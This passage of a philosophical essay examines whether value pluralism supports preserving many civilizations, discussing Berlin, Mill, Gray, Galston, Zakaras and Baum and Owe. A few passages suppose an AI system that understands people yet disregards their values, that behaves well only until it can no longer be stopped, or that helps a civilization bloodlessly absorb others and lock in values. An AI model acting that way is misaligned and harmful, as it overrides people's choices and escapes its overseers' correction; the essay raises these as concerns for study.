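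This premise is plausible. A library with ten copies of the *Iliad* usually gains more from its first copy of the Psalms than from an eleventh *Iliad*. But the premise gives some weight to variety itself, which the answer to Moore does not require. The reply by Berlin and Williams shows that a pluralist can accept this, provided that variety does not override everything else. The premise would then support the complementary pair when the values are of similar importance and people live about equally well by them. It would not justify replacing a decent civilization with a cruel one merely because the cruel one realizes some value that the world lacks.

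### Diversity of values and diversity of cultures

The British philosopher John Gray drew a different conclusion from pluralism. He argued that if there are many intrinsically valuable goods, there must be many valuable ways of combining them, and so many legitimate cultures. He thought that because cultures are incommensurable, nobody can rank them, and liberal principles have no special authority over other traditions.

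Crowder replies that Gray has confused pluralism with cultural relativism. Particular goods are incommensurable, but whole cultures can't be entirely incommensurable, because pluralists recognize some goods that all human beings share. Pluralism therefore mainly supports a diversity of goods, and supports a diversity of cultures only as far as it serves that end. It also favours internally diverse cultures, which gives people grounds to criticize a tradition that suppresses many of its members' goods.

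The distinction between diverse cultures and diverse values greatly affects what is worth preserving. Fifty warrior peoples might have fifty languages and fifty sets of gods but all live for glory and despise everything else. Their cultures would be diverse, but their values would be nearly uniform. If forty-nine of them adopted the customs of the fiftieth, very little would be lost according to the diversity argument, though there might be other reasons for regret, such as the loss of their poetry. If the only people who valued humility took up glory instead, the world would lose a whole kind of value.

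Dimova-Cookson thinks Crowder separates values from cultures too sharply. She argues that people practise values within ways of life, including traditional and authoritarian ones, and that a value is the product of adjusting conflicting demands. Incommensurability might then apply to cultures as well. She is right that some values depend on their setting. A monk's obedience makes little sense without a rule, a superior and brothers who share the same life. But this is a reason to preserve the settings that particular values need, not every culture. A monastery provides the setting for a monk's obedience, and it can exist in a country whose government doesn't demand such obedience.

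Crowder's principle is also difficult to apply to civilizations because he cares about the range of goods that people can actually pursue. In the six-value example, everyone has three values available at home whether the second civilization copies the first or complements it. A complementary civilization adds values to the world, but it gives individuals a wider choice only if they can travel, and everyone can choose among all six only if people can move freely. Crowder's reasons therefore support open borders between different civilizations, but provide little support for different civilizations that are closed to each other. Williams's remark could support closed ones too, but only if a value's existence somewhere makes the world better whether or not it benefits people who can never take part in it.

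### One varied or changing civilization

Glory and humility exclude each other only within one life, or when each needs the whole society to support it, so a soldier and a nun can be citizens of the same country. Other conflicts concern laws and institutions that everyone shares. A country can't have both very high taxes to promote solidarity and very low taxes to promote self-reliance.

In the example, one tolerant civilization could realize five of the six values if only solidarity and self-reliance needed conflicting public institutions. A second civilization would then add one value instead of three. If all three conflicts were private, one civilization could realize all six values and a second would add none. The strength of the case for several civilizations therefore depends on how many important values need the support of a whole society.

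Crowder says a society guided by liberal values cannot have as much solidarity or tradition as socialist or conservative societies. He thinks a vigorous market is probably necessary for diversity, but grants that markets favour self-reliance and the competitive virtues and tend to weaken community and social justice. His account suggests that even the liberal society he recommends would realize some values only weakly, and that societies organized on other principles could realize them more fully.

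A federation might solve part of this problem by letting its provinces set their own taxes, run their own schools and write their own family laws. If the provinces organized their whole societies around different values, they would effectively be separate civilizations, even though they shared an army and a court.

A civilization could also realize all six values by changing over time. It might live by glory, tradition and solidarity for a thousand years, and by humility, innovation and self-reliance for the next thousand. Williams's remark doesn't require values to exist at the same time. If the population stayed the same size, two thousand years of this civilization would contain as many lives devoted to each value as two complementary civilizations existing side by side for one thousand.

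Tradition may be an exception, since part of its value lies in continuity, and a tradition revived after a thousand years would be closer to a reconstruction. Succession is also less reliable than coexistence, because the first age might never end or might give way to one with nearly the same values. If a single civilization locked in the values of glory, tradition and solidarity, the other three values would be missing for as long as the lock-in lasted. Two complementary civilizations would preserve all six even if neither ever changed again.

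## The view that pluralism supports toleration, or nothing at all

The case for a second civilization depends on the premise that a world with more kinds of value is, to that extent, better. Someone can agree with Berlin that many values are real and still reject this premise. John Gray and the American political theorist William Galston think pluralism gives us a reason to leave other people's ways of life alone, though they disagree about what that involves. Matthew Moore and the philosopher Richard Arneson think it gives us no such reason. None of the four concludes from pluralism that anyone should increase the number of values.

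### Gray on peaceful coexistence

Gray thinks liberals have used the word "toleration" for two incompatible ideals. The first, which he associates with Locke and Kant, is a universal regime based on rational agreement about the best way of life. The second, which he associates with Hobbes and Hume, is that people live in peace whether or not they ever agree. He draws this distinction in a passage from *Two Faces of Liberalism*, which Mere Orthodoxy reprints in *jake gray on the two faces of liberalism*. If pluralism is true, there is no single best way of life to agree on, so Gray would give up the first ideal and keep the second.

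Gray calls the second ideal *modus vivendi*, meaning terms on which people with conflicting values can live together. Prospect's *What is a liberal society* quotes his hope for a society that values toleration "as a condition of peace" and welcomes different ways of living. But he believes that every regime must meet a universal moral minimum. Enzo Rossi (2017), in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism*, argues that this approach deals with diversity better than the usual defences of liberalism do, but that it requires liberalism to give up its claim to be superior to other kinds of regime, which Gray would accept.

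In some respects, Gray's ideal resembles a world of many civilizations. Galston reports in *Liberal Pluralism Between Monism and Diversity* (2004) that Gray thinks no one kind of regime can contain the full range of good human lives. Nathan Gardels writes in *What Comes After Liberalism* that Gray has more recently imagined a new Middle Ages of plural jurisdictions.

Gray's argument starts from the fact that people already live in different ways and need to avoid fighting about it. If nine of ten civilizations faded away without a war, the remaining one would have no other civilization to fight. His remark about the range of good lives implies that some of them would disappear under a single regime. To make this a reason for keeping several regimes, he would have to add that those lives ought to continue, which peace does not require.

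Coexistence isn't neutral between ways of life either. In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, Roger Hausheer imagines a member of a warrior nation who would rather dominate others, or die trying, than live peacefully beside them. Gray can rightly reply that everyone else has good reason to stop the warrior. But he would then be ranking peace above glory, and he objects when liberals rank liberty above other values in the same way.

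Terms of peace also depend on power. Hobbes thought people had reason to make peace because even the weakest could kill the strongest. A civilization with a large enough lead in AI might be able to absorb the others at almost no risk, and its leaders would then lack Hobbes's reason for keeping the peace. The moral minimum would still forbid a massacre, but it is much less clear that it would forbid a bloodless takeover that replaced everyone's values over two or three generations and left them healthy and content.

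### Galston on who has to justify what

Galston argues that people who want to impose a way of life cannot give everyone a valid reason to accept it, because no ranking of values binds every rational person. He concludes that it is unreasonable for a state to force a ranking on its citizens. His argument relies on a principle he calls expressive liberty, a presumption that individuals and groups may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning and value. Leslie Green, in a review of Galston's *Liberal Pluralism*, quotes his summary that liberalism "is about the protection of legitimate diversity."

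In Galston's example, a legislator wants everyone to adopt way of life T, claiming it is better for all of them than U, V or W. The citizens reply that they prefer U, V or W. If pluralism is true, the legislator can't prove them wrong.

The political theorist Alex Zakaras, in *A Liberal Pluralism* (2013; also published in Portuguese as *Um Pluralismo Liberal*, 2018), answers that the legislator never needed to prove it. He imagines rulers who admit that many ways of life are good, including some that they ban. These rulers argue that most people, when they choose freely, end up in lives with no real value, such as the pursuit of possessions and easy pleasure. They expect to save more people from such lives by enforcing one good way of life. Zakaras compares this to the argument of the British judge Patrick Devlin, who defended laws against homosexuality in the 1950s because he thought that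 society would disintegrate without a shared morality.

Suppose a free society offers twenty good ways of life, but only three in ten of its members live by any of them. A strict society allows just one good way of life, and eight in ten live by it. A pluralist can consistently prefer the free society because it has more kinds of good life, or the strict one because more of its members live good lives. Zakaras quotes Neal's remark that a liberal society may let more flowers bloom, but "it might also enable more weeds to grow". Liberals can object that governments are bad at telling good ways of life from bad ones. Zakaras calls this a powerful objection but points out that it has little to do with pluralism.

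He concludes that Galston's argument depends entirely on expressive liberty, and that Galston cannot derive it from pluralism. He agrees that a state owes its citizens some argument for what it imposes. But an argument can be good enough without showing that the chosen way of life is better than every alternative. Berlin seems to have come to a similar view. In 1997, the year he died, he wrote that pluralism allows all kinds of illiberal policies.

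Zakaras identifies two premises that would make Galston's argument work. One is that people are not very malleable, so forcing them all into one mould stunts many of them. The other is that how individuals fare matters morally, not whether abstract things like values and cultures flourish. Both are plausible, and Berlin took both from Mill. But the first describes human beings as they are now, and it would be false of a population whose rulers had designed its dispositions. The second makes a civilization's worth depend on what it does for its members, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to defend civilizations as such.

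### From way of life 34 to way of life 47

Arneson (2009), in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, rejects Galston's claim that pluralism creates a presumption in favour of liberty. He thinks it is a mistake to treat incommensurability as a reason for toleration, so he sees no point in asking how far the presumption extends. A person can accept all this and still firmly defend toleration, for example because persecution hurts people. Arneson also separates the philosophical issue from the empirical question of whether a society could keep order if most of its members believed that pluralism entitled them to live as they liked.

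Moore reaches a similar conclusion. A reason to tolerate other ways of life would have to outweigh people's reasons for suppressing them, and he thinks a pluralist has no scale for showing that it does. He imagines someone moving a people from way of life 34 to way of life 47, which is just as good. A monist who believed 34 was best could complain that the people were now worse off, but it is not obvious what a pluralist could complain about.

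Moore is wrong to regard pluralism as a kind of relativism, though this case shows why he does. A relativist can judge the move only by the standards of 34 or of 47, and a pluralist also seems to have no common standard to judge it by. But the pluralist, unlike the relativist, thinks the world has lost something good, however happy everyone is with 47. Moore is still right to ask what difference this belief makes to what anyone should do.

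If 47 and 34 are exactly equal, moving from 34 to 47 achieves nothing, so even a slight loss is enough to condemn the move. But when pluralists say that neither way of life is better, they usually mean that the two are unranked, and a small loss may not change that. In the earlier comparison, the Christian commonwealth scored 6.9 and the Roman republic 4.1 when charity had most of the weight. If the new commonwealth lost a full point of valour and a full point of charity by converting the Romans, it would still score higher on those weights, by 5.9 to 4.1, so the two societies would remain unranked. Comparing the outcomes therefore doesn't rule out the conversion, even though it would be wasteful.

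What is wrong with the move depends mostly on how it happens. If soldiers carry it out, children lose their parents' language, old people can no longer do the work they are good at, and anyone who resists may go to prison. These are wrongs against particular people, even if way 47 is somewhat better. If the government instead leaves the adults alone and raises their children from infancy to want way 47, most of the harm is gone. Galston could still object that someone made the choice for the children, though all parents do that to some extent. A defender of the diversity argument could object if nobody else lived by way 34, but not if a neighbouring people did. If way 47 had also been extinct until then, the defender might even welcome the move.

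Gray, Galston and Moore disagree about changes to whole civilizations that nobody can undo. Gray would condemn a conquest because it breaks the peace. He would have little objection if a civilization's own rulers made the change and stayed above the moral minimum. The permanence of the change would not trouble him much, because he would think a permanent peace, if anything, better than a temporary one.

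A change that cannot be undone imposes way 47 on every later generation, and Galston's presumption protects those people too. But Zakaras reports that Galston makes an exception, because he thinks a state does no wrong by enforcing a way of life on which everyone agrees. Galston presumably had a small, close-knit society in mind. Rulers who chose the preferences of their successors, as MacAskill imagines, could manufacture that agreement, and the exception would then permit a lock-in. To prevent this, Galston would need to add that agreement counts only if people could have come to disagree. That condition is sensible, but he would have to argue for it separately.

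For Moore and Arneson, pluralism gives no reason to care whether the change is permanent. If a century of 47 is not worse than a century of 34, a million years of 47 need not be worse than a million years of 34. Other reasons against the change might grow stronger with time, but they would apply whether or not values were plural. For instance, if the change made people slightly more miserable, making it permanent would be terrible.

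### Reasons without a general rule

Fifteen years earlier, Berlin and Williams had answered part of this objection. Crowder had argued in a 1994 article that when incommensurable values conflict, people run out of reasons and must rely on their own preferences. Berlin and Williams thought he had confused the pluralist claim that reason does not require one value to win every conflict with the claim that reason offers no guidance in any particular conflict. Pluralists do not make the second claim, and Berlin and Williams considered it obviously false.

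Berlin and Williams give the example of loyalty and justice. Neither always comes first, yet a woman who finds that her brother has taken ten pounds from the office till may reasonably keep quiet and make him put it back. If he has killed someone, she should not keep quiet. Reasonable people could discuss both cases and agree about them without a rule that covers both. Berlin and Williams add that a rule such as "justice always beats loyalty" would be no more rational than these judgements, since people who disagree about the cases will probably disagree about the rule too.

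The reply also explains that Moore's case is so hard to judge because the numbers 34 and 47 leave out everything that could count as a reason. Suppose 34 is the life of a herding people who will share their last food with a stranger, and 47 is the life of a prosperous trading city. We can then ask whether the herders want to move, whether their pastures are drying up, and whether anyone else still practises such hospitality. If no one else does, that may be one reason against the move. For Berlin and Williams, variety is one value among others, so drought might outweigh it, but a trading company's wish for tidier borders probably would not.

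This shows that favouring variety is consistent with pluralism, but not that pluralism requires it. Berlin and Williams did not claim that it does. They even sided with Crowder against one argument from pluralism to tolerance, remarking that the connections between the two are "by no means simple". Ella Myers's *From Pluralism to Liberalism* (2010) reads Berlin's defence of liberal values the same way, describing it, in words that Zakaras quotes, as a stand "neither necessitated nor ruled out by pluralism". Arneson is therefore right that a reason to tolerate or preserve must come from something other than pluralism. But Moore is wrong if he means that pluralists cannot have such a reason without abandoning their pluralism.

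A ruler who gives variety no weight is harder to answer. Someone could describe the herders' hospitality to him in detail and hope that he comes to care about it. If he understands all of it and still doesn't care, pluralism offers no further argument. The same is true of many moral disagreements, including ones about cruelty, so this is not a special weakness of the case for variety. But it means that a great deal depends on the character of the people in power.

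### Whether pluralists tend to be tolerant

On Zakaras's reading of Berlin's essay on Mill, Berlin himself thought that pluralism makes people tolerant mainly through its psychological effects. A monist who is confident in her own way of life has to regard most others as mistakes, so she has little motive to look at them closely. A relativist may look, but only out of idle curiosity, since nothing he finds could matter to him. A pluralist can admire another way of life without doubting her own. This gives her a reason to understand it, and people are more reluctant to destroy ways of life they understand.

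Zakaras finds this attractive but notes its limits. A pluralist might believe that there are only five good ways of life, that everyone knows what they are, and that governments should stamp out the rest. To support toleration, she would also need to believe, as Berlin did, that we learn about values from history and experience and may always discover more. Pluralism is also not necessary for tolerance, since Mill was a tolerant monist. Gray and the philosopher John Kekes are pluralists who do not endorse liberalism, and Crowder asks whether liberals are supposed to call them psychologically abnormal. Zakaras replies that Berlin meant a broad tendency, not a law.

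He also sets a demanding standard for tolerance. It is genuine only if people remain tolerant after a shift in power that would let them destroy other ways of life "without substantial cost to themselves". Gray's terms of peace might fail in exactly this situation. If Berlin's psychology is right, it could restrain a civilization that no longer had anything to fear from its neighbours.

Pluralists' broad tendency toward tolerance is not much protection, though, when only a few people decide. Suppose nine in ten pluralists are tolerant. A hundred of them, chosen at random, would almost certainly vote against suppressing a neighbouring civilization, but if one chosen at random decided alone, there would be a one in ten chance of suppression.

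The same problem arises for an artificial mind, and it may be worse. A million copies of one AI system share one set of dispositions, so they resemble the single ruler more than the hundred voters. We also have little reason to expect Berlin's mechanism to work in an AI. It depends on sympathetic understanding, and although understanding and sympathy often occur together in humans, a swindler can understand his victims without sympathizing with them. An AI might predict in detail how the herders would feel about losing their way of life and give those feelings no weight. It might also recite the case for pluralism perfectly without the belief affecting what it did.

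On the other hand, Berlin thought people needed sympathy because they have a natural urge to curtail one another's liberty, and an AI need not have that urge. Its developers might also be able to train it to leave other ways of life alone without first persuading it that values are plural. Whether such training worked would be an empirical question. By Zakaras's standard, the answer would depend on how the system behaves once it can no longer be stopped, when it would be too late to correct a failure.

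Even genuine sympathy with a way of life may not lead anyone to keep it going. Vico entered into the minds of the Homeric Greeks more than two thousand years after the last of them had died. A civilization of people with his gift for sympathy, and with good archives, might understand every way of life that had ever existed while practising only one. Zakaras observes that Berlin rarely praised diversity as such, and that he admired people like Vico and Herder more than the cultures they studied.

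### When a people gives up its own values

So far, someone else has made the change. Suppose instead that the herders visit the trading city, like what they see and decide to move there, and that nobody has threatened or deceived them.

| | May they give up their old way of life? | Do outsiders have a reason to keep it alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | Yes, if the peace holds | Not for the sake of peace |
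| Galston | Yes, and anyone who stops them must justify it | Expressive liberty supplies none |
| Moore and Arneson | Pluralism does not settle this | Pluralism supplies none |
| Berlin and Williams | Usually, since liberty matters too | Possibly, if variety matters enough in this case |

Outsiders who did have such a reason could act on it without using force. They might pay for a school in the herders' language, buy pasture for anyone who wanted to stay, or tell the herders what outsiders would miss about them. Galston's presumption covers groups as well as individuals, so if one family in ten preferred the old life, the others could not make them leave. But even if everyone respects the rights of those who remain, a way of life that needs its own courts, markets and holy days may not survive the loss of nine-tenths of its people. Some practices, such as hospitality to strangers, may survive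 in a few dozen tents.

The herders can also choose only for themselves. If they moved to the city and had an AI system ensure that none of their descendants ever went back, Galston could object on their descendants' behalf. He would be defending the descendants' freedom to return to herding, so he would have no complaint if they all chose to stay in the city.

The same reasoning applies to a larger example. Ten civilizations might exist today, and every thousand years one of them might freely adopt the values of the largest. After nine thousand years, only one value system would be left. Nobody would have used force, and each people would have had the right to change its values. Someone who regretted the result would have to explain what was good about having ten value systems.

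## Whether either argument makes diversity good for its own sake

When nine peoples freely adopt the values of a tenth, nobody can object to how it happened, so any regret must be about what the world has lost. The removal test can show whether Mill or Berlin gives grounds for that regret. In this test, we suppose that people could get everything variety produces in some other way, and check whether there is still a reason to keep many civilizations.

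### Four arguments without their products

In his argument about individuality, Mill values variety because it helps people develop their own powers. One tolerant civilization could contain all the ways of life they need for this, in which case the argument gives no reason to keep a second. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin concedes to James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge who attacked *On Liberty*, that honest, independent people have grown up at least as often in strict communities, such as those of the Scottish Calvinists, as in tolerant ones. If so, variety helps individuality but isn't necessary for it.

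In Mill's argument from learning, diversity is even more plainly valuable for what it produces, which is knowledge of how to live. Once people have that knowledge, they need no more experiments, except as insurance against a change in circumstances. Even if records could never replace living examples, because only someone who lives by a set of values can say what that is like from the inside, the examples would still be a means to knowledge.

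Berlin's thesis is harder to test because it is a claim about values, not about what diversity produces. People who rely on it usually want room for conflicting values. If one civilization had enough room for all of them, the thesis would give no reason to want another.

The diversity argument comes closer to showing that diversity is good for its own sake. Williams and Crowder think a world without humility lacks something, and a defender of the argument can say this even if everyone in that world is content and at peace. But the argument supports keeping a civilization only as a home for some kind of value that the world would otherwise lack.

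| Argument | What people want from variety | Another way to get it | What remains of the case for many civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | People who develop their own powers | One tolerant civilization with many ways of life | Nothing, unless dissenters need a refuge |
| Learning | Knowledge of how to live | Completed trials and good records | Nothing, unless circumstances change |
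| Berlin's thesis | Room for conflicting values | One civilization with room for them all | Nothing from the thesis alone |
| The diversity argument | More kinds of real value | The fewest civilizations that can realize them all | A reason to keep any civilization that alone realizes some value |

### The gap in Berlin's case

Berlin holds that mercy, liberty and glory are each good for their own sake, but it doesn't follow that having all three is a further good. For example, a mother can love each of her children for their own sake without also valuing how different they are.

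The scores for the Roman republic and the Christian commonwealth show the gap more exactly. The republic scored 9 for valour and 2 for charity, and the commonwealth scored 2 for valour and 9 for charity. Suppose a world has room for two societies and we add up their scores.

| World | Valour | Charity | Score with 70% on valour | Score with equal weights | Score with 70% on charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
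| Two republics | 18 | 4 | 13.8 | 11 | 8.2 |
| One of each | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Two commonwealths | 4 | 18 | 8.2 | 11 | 13.8 |

No weighting puts the mixed world alone in first place. When charity matters more, the mixed world beats the two republics but loses to the two commonwealths, and when valour matters more, the opposite happens. So a pluralist who counts only these two values has no reason to think the mixed world is the best of the three. She might pick it out of caution, since it never scores below 11. But caution makes most sense for someone who thinks there is a correct weighting and doesn't know what it is, and Berlin thinks there is none.

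A bonus of three points for containing both kinds of society would put the mixed world first on every permitted weighting. That bonus is the value of variety itself, and anyone who includes it has to argue for it. A weaker assumption is that each further society devoted to valour adds less than the one before. The mixed world would then come first on weights near the middle, though perhaps not at the extremes.

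Boutland treats diversity as a standard for judging societies, but this might not give us a reason to keep many different civilizations either. If the standard requires only that each society be internally diverse, a thousand copies of one tolerant civilization would meet it.

### What Mill and Berlin really prized

In *John Stuart Mill and the Ends of Life*, a memorial lecture given a hundred years after *On Liberty* appeared, Berlin (1959) argued that Mill cared about diversity in a way his official argument didn't support. Mill kept saying that happiness was the only end, but according to Berlin he stretched the word until it meant little more than getting what one wishes for. Berlin thought that what Mill came to value most was diversity and fullness of life, including whatever is unique in a person, a group or a civilization, rather than rationality or contentment.

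There is good evidence that Mill admired variety itself and didn't recommend it only for its effects. He chose as the epigraph to *On Liberty* a sentence in which Humboldt proclaims "the absolute and essential importance of human development in its richest diversity." In the third chapter he says that people who cultivate what is individual in themselves become noble and beautiful to contemplate, and that human life becomes richer and more varied too.

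Humboldt also gives an argument that could justify the admiration. If one person can show only one human perfection at a time, the full range of human powers can appear only across many different lives. Variety would then be part of humanity's development, as movements are parts of a symphony. If some of those powers need a whole society to sustain them, as the public courage of a Roman citizen perhaps did, then having several civilizations could also be part of that good. This is the best case for thinking that Mill offers a reason to keep many civilizations and that this reason would pass the removal test.

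The rest of the text doesn't support the view that Mill valued diversity for its own sake, however. In the same passage he explains that when there is more life in the units, there is more in the mass they make up. He attributes the richness of the whole to the people in it and doesn't count the pattern they form as a further good. The chapter's title names individuality, not variety, as one of the elements of well-being. He was willing to see the Bretons absorbed into France, and he thought diversity of opinion was good only until people became much better at seeing all sides of the truth.

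Another passage in Berlin's lecture supports the same conclusion. Berlin says Mill's central conviction is that people are human because they can choose, and can choose evil as well as good. Choice and variety usually go together, but not always. If a hundred people each think seriously about entering a monastery, visit one, and then decide to marry, they have all made a real choice, yet they all live in the same way. Mill would have to count this as a poor result if he valued variety above everything, but if he valued choice, he would only want to know whether the monastery had been a real possibility for them. He worried about uniformity mostly because it removes such possibilities, so the second answer fits him better.

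Berlin's own position is less clear. He and Williams defended the view that a pluralist can think variety especially important. He also listed variety among the values that people acquired with the Romantic movement, and by his own standard an end that people can live by is a real value. The political theorist George Kateb complains that Berlin looks at cultures as if they were works of art, and that he values personal freedom because it keeps cultures plural.

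But when Berlin argues for pluralism, he gives other reasons. At the end of *Two Concepts of Liberty* he calls it a truer and more humane ideal than the goals of people who want a disciplined, authoritarian order. He considers it truer because human goals are many and in conflict, as pluralism holds, and more humane because it doesn't deprive people, for the sake of some remote ideal, of what they find indispensable to their lives. He doesn't mention the beauty of a varied world in either reason. Berlin probably valued variety for its own sake, as one value among many, but he didn't derive that value from pluralism. A reader can accept everything he says about conflicting values without valuing variety for its own sake.

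### Stephen's sober nation

Stephen's *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* ran in the *Pall Mall Gazette* from November 1872 and came out as a book in March 1873, a few weeks before Mill died. In it, Stephen accepted that there are many ways of being good but bluntly denied that this makes variety good. A nation in which everyone was sober, he argued, would be less varied than one in which half the people were habitual drunkards, but it would be happier and better.

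In his foreword to a modern edition, *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), Stuart Warner explains that Stephen valued liberty as a means to the well-being of society and wanted to judge each case by its advantages and disadvantages. Stephen compared asking how much liberty people should have to asking how large a hole in a water pipe should be, which nobody can answer without knowing what the water is for. He judged variety the same way in his remark about drunkards, and was not asking for uniformity.

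The example refutes the views that more variety always makes a society better overall and that every difference between people adds something good. Mill held neither view. He thought drunkards were wasting their lives, and he defended their liberty because they mostly harmed themselves.

Variety could still be one good among others, though the misery of drunkenness easily outweighs it. Or variety could be good only among things that are themselves good. Williams's argument needs only the second claim, because it concerns the number of real values, and drunkenness isn't one.

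Thomas Aquinas pointed out that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone. Baum and Owe take this as an early statement of the case for variety. A stone is less good than an angel, but there is nothing wrong with it. Stephen, by contrast, added something bad to the nation, so his example can't show whether adding a lesser good would improve it. A fairer test would compare a nation of sober engineers with one in which half the people are sober poets. His verdict is much less obvious there, even to someone who thinks engineering is the better occupation.

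Drunkenness also does a great deal of harm, which the removal test requires us to set aside. Baum and Owe discuss a similar example from the philosopher Sahotra Sarkar, who observed that a wealthy population becomes more diverse if some of its members become poor. They ask us to compare a pair of wealthy families with a pair in which one family is wealthy and the other poor, and to suppose that all four families are equally happy. The objection to diversity is then much weaker, although they don't find it obvious that the mixed pair is better in itself either. We could likewise imagine that the drinkers in Stephen's nation are as healthy, kind and happy as their neighbours, but he hardly had such people in mind.

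Limiting the claim to good ways of life creates a problem, because somebody has to decide which ones are good. Stephen could safely call drunkenness bad. But he also thought that men had more intellectual force and vigour of character than women, and that the law of marriage should treat them differently for that reason, so he would have been a poor judge of which variations on family life were worth keeping.

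### A capsule, a box and a genie

Most examples of diversity bring in other goods and harms, as Stephen's did. Baum and Owe try to remove them with three thought experiments.

In the first, something is about to destroy the universe, and humanity can save only what fits in a small space capsule that will last forever. Given a choice among cups, balls and shoes, Baum and Owe would send one of each rather than three cups, though nobody will ever see them. They admit that this preference might reflect the objects' connection with a lost human world, much as Napoleon's hat is valued for its connection with him. So they replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, about which we know only that they differ from one another. They would still prefer one of each, even if a random process filled the capsule without any human choice. They conclude with some confidence that diversity sometimes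 has intrinsic value.

The invented objects remove the connection with humanity, but the chooser doesn't know what they are worth, and that ignorance could explain the preference just as well. Suppose dombits are worth 9 each and the other two kinds are worth nothing. Three objects of one kind, chosen blindly, would be worth 27 one time in three and nothing otherwise, or 9 on average. One of each is worth 9 for certain. Someone who dislikes gambling with the last three things in existence would choose one of each without caring about diversity. Letting a random process fill the capsule doesn't help, because a cautious person can also hope for the safe outcome. The cups, balls and shoes avoid this problem but have the problem of Napoleon's hat, so neither version isolates diversity completely.

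Baum and Owe would also choose three different kinds of people, including people with different moral views, provided that each would live equally well. Differences in moral views are the closest case to civilizations with different values. But as Baum and Owe note, someone confident in her moral views will think that people who disagree are pursuing worse ends. Berlin's pluralism weakens this objection only for real values, not for every moral view that somebody holds.

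They are least sure about variety among bad things. If the capsule had to carry three people in excruciating pain, they tentatively think it would be better for all three to suffer the same kind of pain than three different kinds. If this is right, the value of variety depends on the value of what varies, which is the restriction Stephen's example requires.

In the second experiment, a box makes whatever people put in it as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. Baum and Owe are somewhat drawn to a happy medium between monotony and jumble. They still favour more diversity, because they suspect that the medium's appeal is partly aesthetic, partly a habit formed in a world where too much variety causes trouble, and partly a failure to grasp very complicated things. But if they had to fill a hundred places, they would choose about 80 to 90 types and repeat some of them, so that the overall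 pattern would vary as well.

The condition that nothing else changes is very hard to meet for civilizations. In Baum and Owe's example, the box could give everyone a common language and a different second language, and most of daily life might go on as before. But a people's families, laws and ambitions depend on what they think worth having, so the box could not give them new ends and leave the rest of their lives the same. An intuition that favours the box for languages is therefore weak evidence about value systems.

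In the third thought experiment, a genie will rearrange the cosmos in whatever way is morally best. Baum and Owe took the idea from debates about what a very powerful AI might do. If well-being is what matters, the best arrangement might be one pattern of matter that produces a great deal of it, repeated everywhere. A more varied cosmos would then contain less well-being. One author would not accept less well-being for the sake of diversity and would use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give diversity a small weight of its own. They agree that it matters much less than other intrinsic values.

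Giving diversity even a small weight can mean far fewer happy lives. If the cosmos could hold a trillion, giving up a tenth of one per cent of them would mean a billion fewer. Using diversity only to break ties is much more modest if well-being is the only other value, since exact ties would be rare. But if Berlin is right, many of the largest choices are between options that nobody can rank. Diversity would not make one of those options better overall, for the same reason that one more public bath doesn't make Rome better than the monastery. It could still give the chooser a sensible reason to pick one, and a pluralist would often need such reasons.

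All of this evidence consists of two people's intuitions, as Baum and Owe openly acknowledge. They expect others to share their reaction to the capsule, and they list the low importance of diversity among their less certain findings. Intuitions are a normal starting point in ethics, and the philosopher George Sher goes too far if he dismisses these as mere taste, because the same complaint would apply to most claims about what is good in itself. But two reactions, one of them open to a simpler explanation, are only weak evidence. They make it reasonable to believe that variety among good things has some value of its own, but they don't support accepting much suffering to get more of it.

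### The assimilation machine

Cultures have mostly disappeared through conquest, poverty or pressure, so it is hard to tell whether we regret the loss itself or how it happened. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Levy devised a case that separates the two. As Baum and Owe describe it, members of a disadvantaged minority willingly enter a machine that painlessly turns them into members of the majority. Levy's examples are Inuit or Aboriginal Australians who become English-speaking Western liberals. They may even gain, because they now enjoy the advantages of the dominant culture. Levy thinks the disappearance of their culture would still seem bad, and Baum and Owe agree.

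In the machine case, diversity is lost without coercion. Suppose instead that rulers force a tenth of the majority to live by a newly invented culture, with its own language and gods. The world would become more diverse, but almost everyone would condemn the rulers. Coercion is therefore wrong even when it increases diversity, and an argument against forced assimilation needn't mention diversity.

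Levy's choice of examples makes the intuition harder to trust. Governments in Canada and Australia took Inuit and Aboriginal children from their families to assimilate them, and a reader who recoils from the machine may be remembering that. A better example would be a rich, secure minority that nobody has ever mistreated. People would probably still feel some regret, but it may be weaker.

Even the regret that remains may not be about diversity. Levy adapts an argument that the philosopher Elliott Sober made about endangered species. Losing one of two cultures halves their number, but losing one of five thousand lowers it by only 0.02 per cent, which hardly reduces diversity. Yet the loss of one culture among thousands seems serious, so Levy concludes that the value of diversity can't fully explain our reaction. Baum and Owe find this plausible, and add that diversity may still explain part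 of the reaction.

If the machine instead turned the Inuit into an entirely new people, just as different from the majority as the Inuit had been, the world would contain as many cultures as before, and they would be equally unlike one another. Anyone who still feels a loss must care about Inuit culture in particular, perhaps because of its history and the people who made it. That would be final value of the sort that Napoleon's hat has.

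Joachim Boldt made a similar distinction in a paper on whether to create new species. According to Baum and Owe, he thinks the awe people feel at the variety of life is a reason to protect existing species but not to create new ones. The same would be true of civilizations if what matters is attachment to particular ones. A people who wanted to keep living by their own values could appeal to their history and to what those values mean to them. A founder who wanted to settle ten empty planets with ten invented value systems could not make that appeal, and would have to show that each system added something good that the world lacked.

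## Whether advanced AI would finish the experiments or prevent them

A founder who wanted to settle ten planets with ten invented value systems could hardly show in advance what each would add. On Mill's view, somebody would have to try them to find out. Advanced AI might make the experiments unnecessary by letting people find out without trying them. Or it might let someone lock in everyone's values while people still had a great deal to learn from the experiments.

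### Mill's time limit

Mill calls experiments in living useful "while mankind are imperfect", and he never claimed that people would need them forever. In the previous chapter of *On Liberty*, he predicts that as people improve, the number of doctrines nobody disputes will keep growing. He adds that one could almost measure human well-being by how many important truths have reached that point. He calls this narrowing of the range of opinion both inevitable and indispensable.

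Mill also thinks that once a belief has no opponents, its holders forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. His example is the Christianity of his day. Believers revered the sayings about the blessedness of the poor and about giving away one's cloak, but he reckoned that not one in a thousand lived by them. The rest followed the customs of their nation, class or church. The first Christians, who had to defend their creed to a hostile world, had a much livelier sense of what it meant. A civilization that settled on excellent values could decline in the same way. Its members might keep saying that everyone was free to leave without noticing that nobody dared to.

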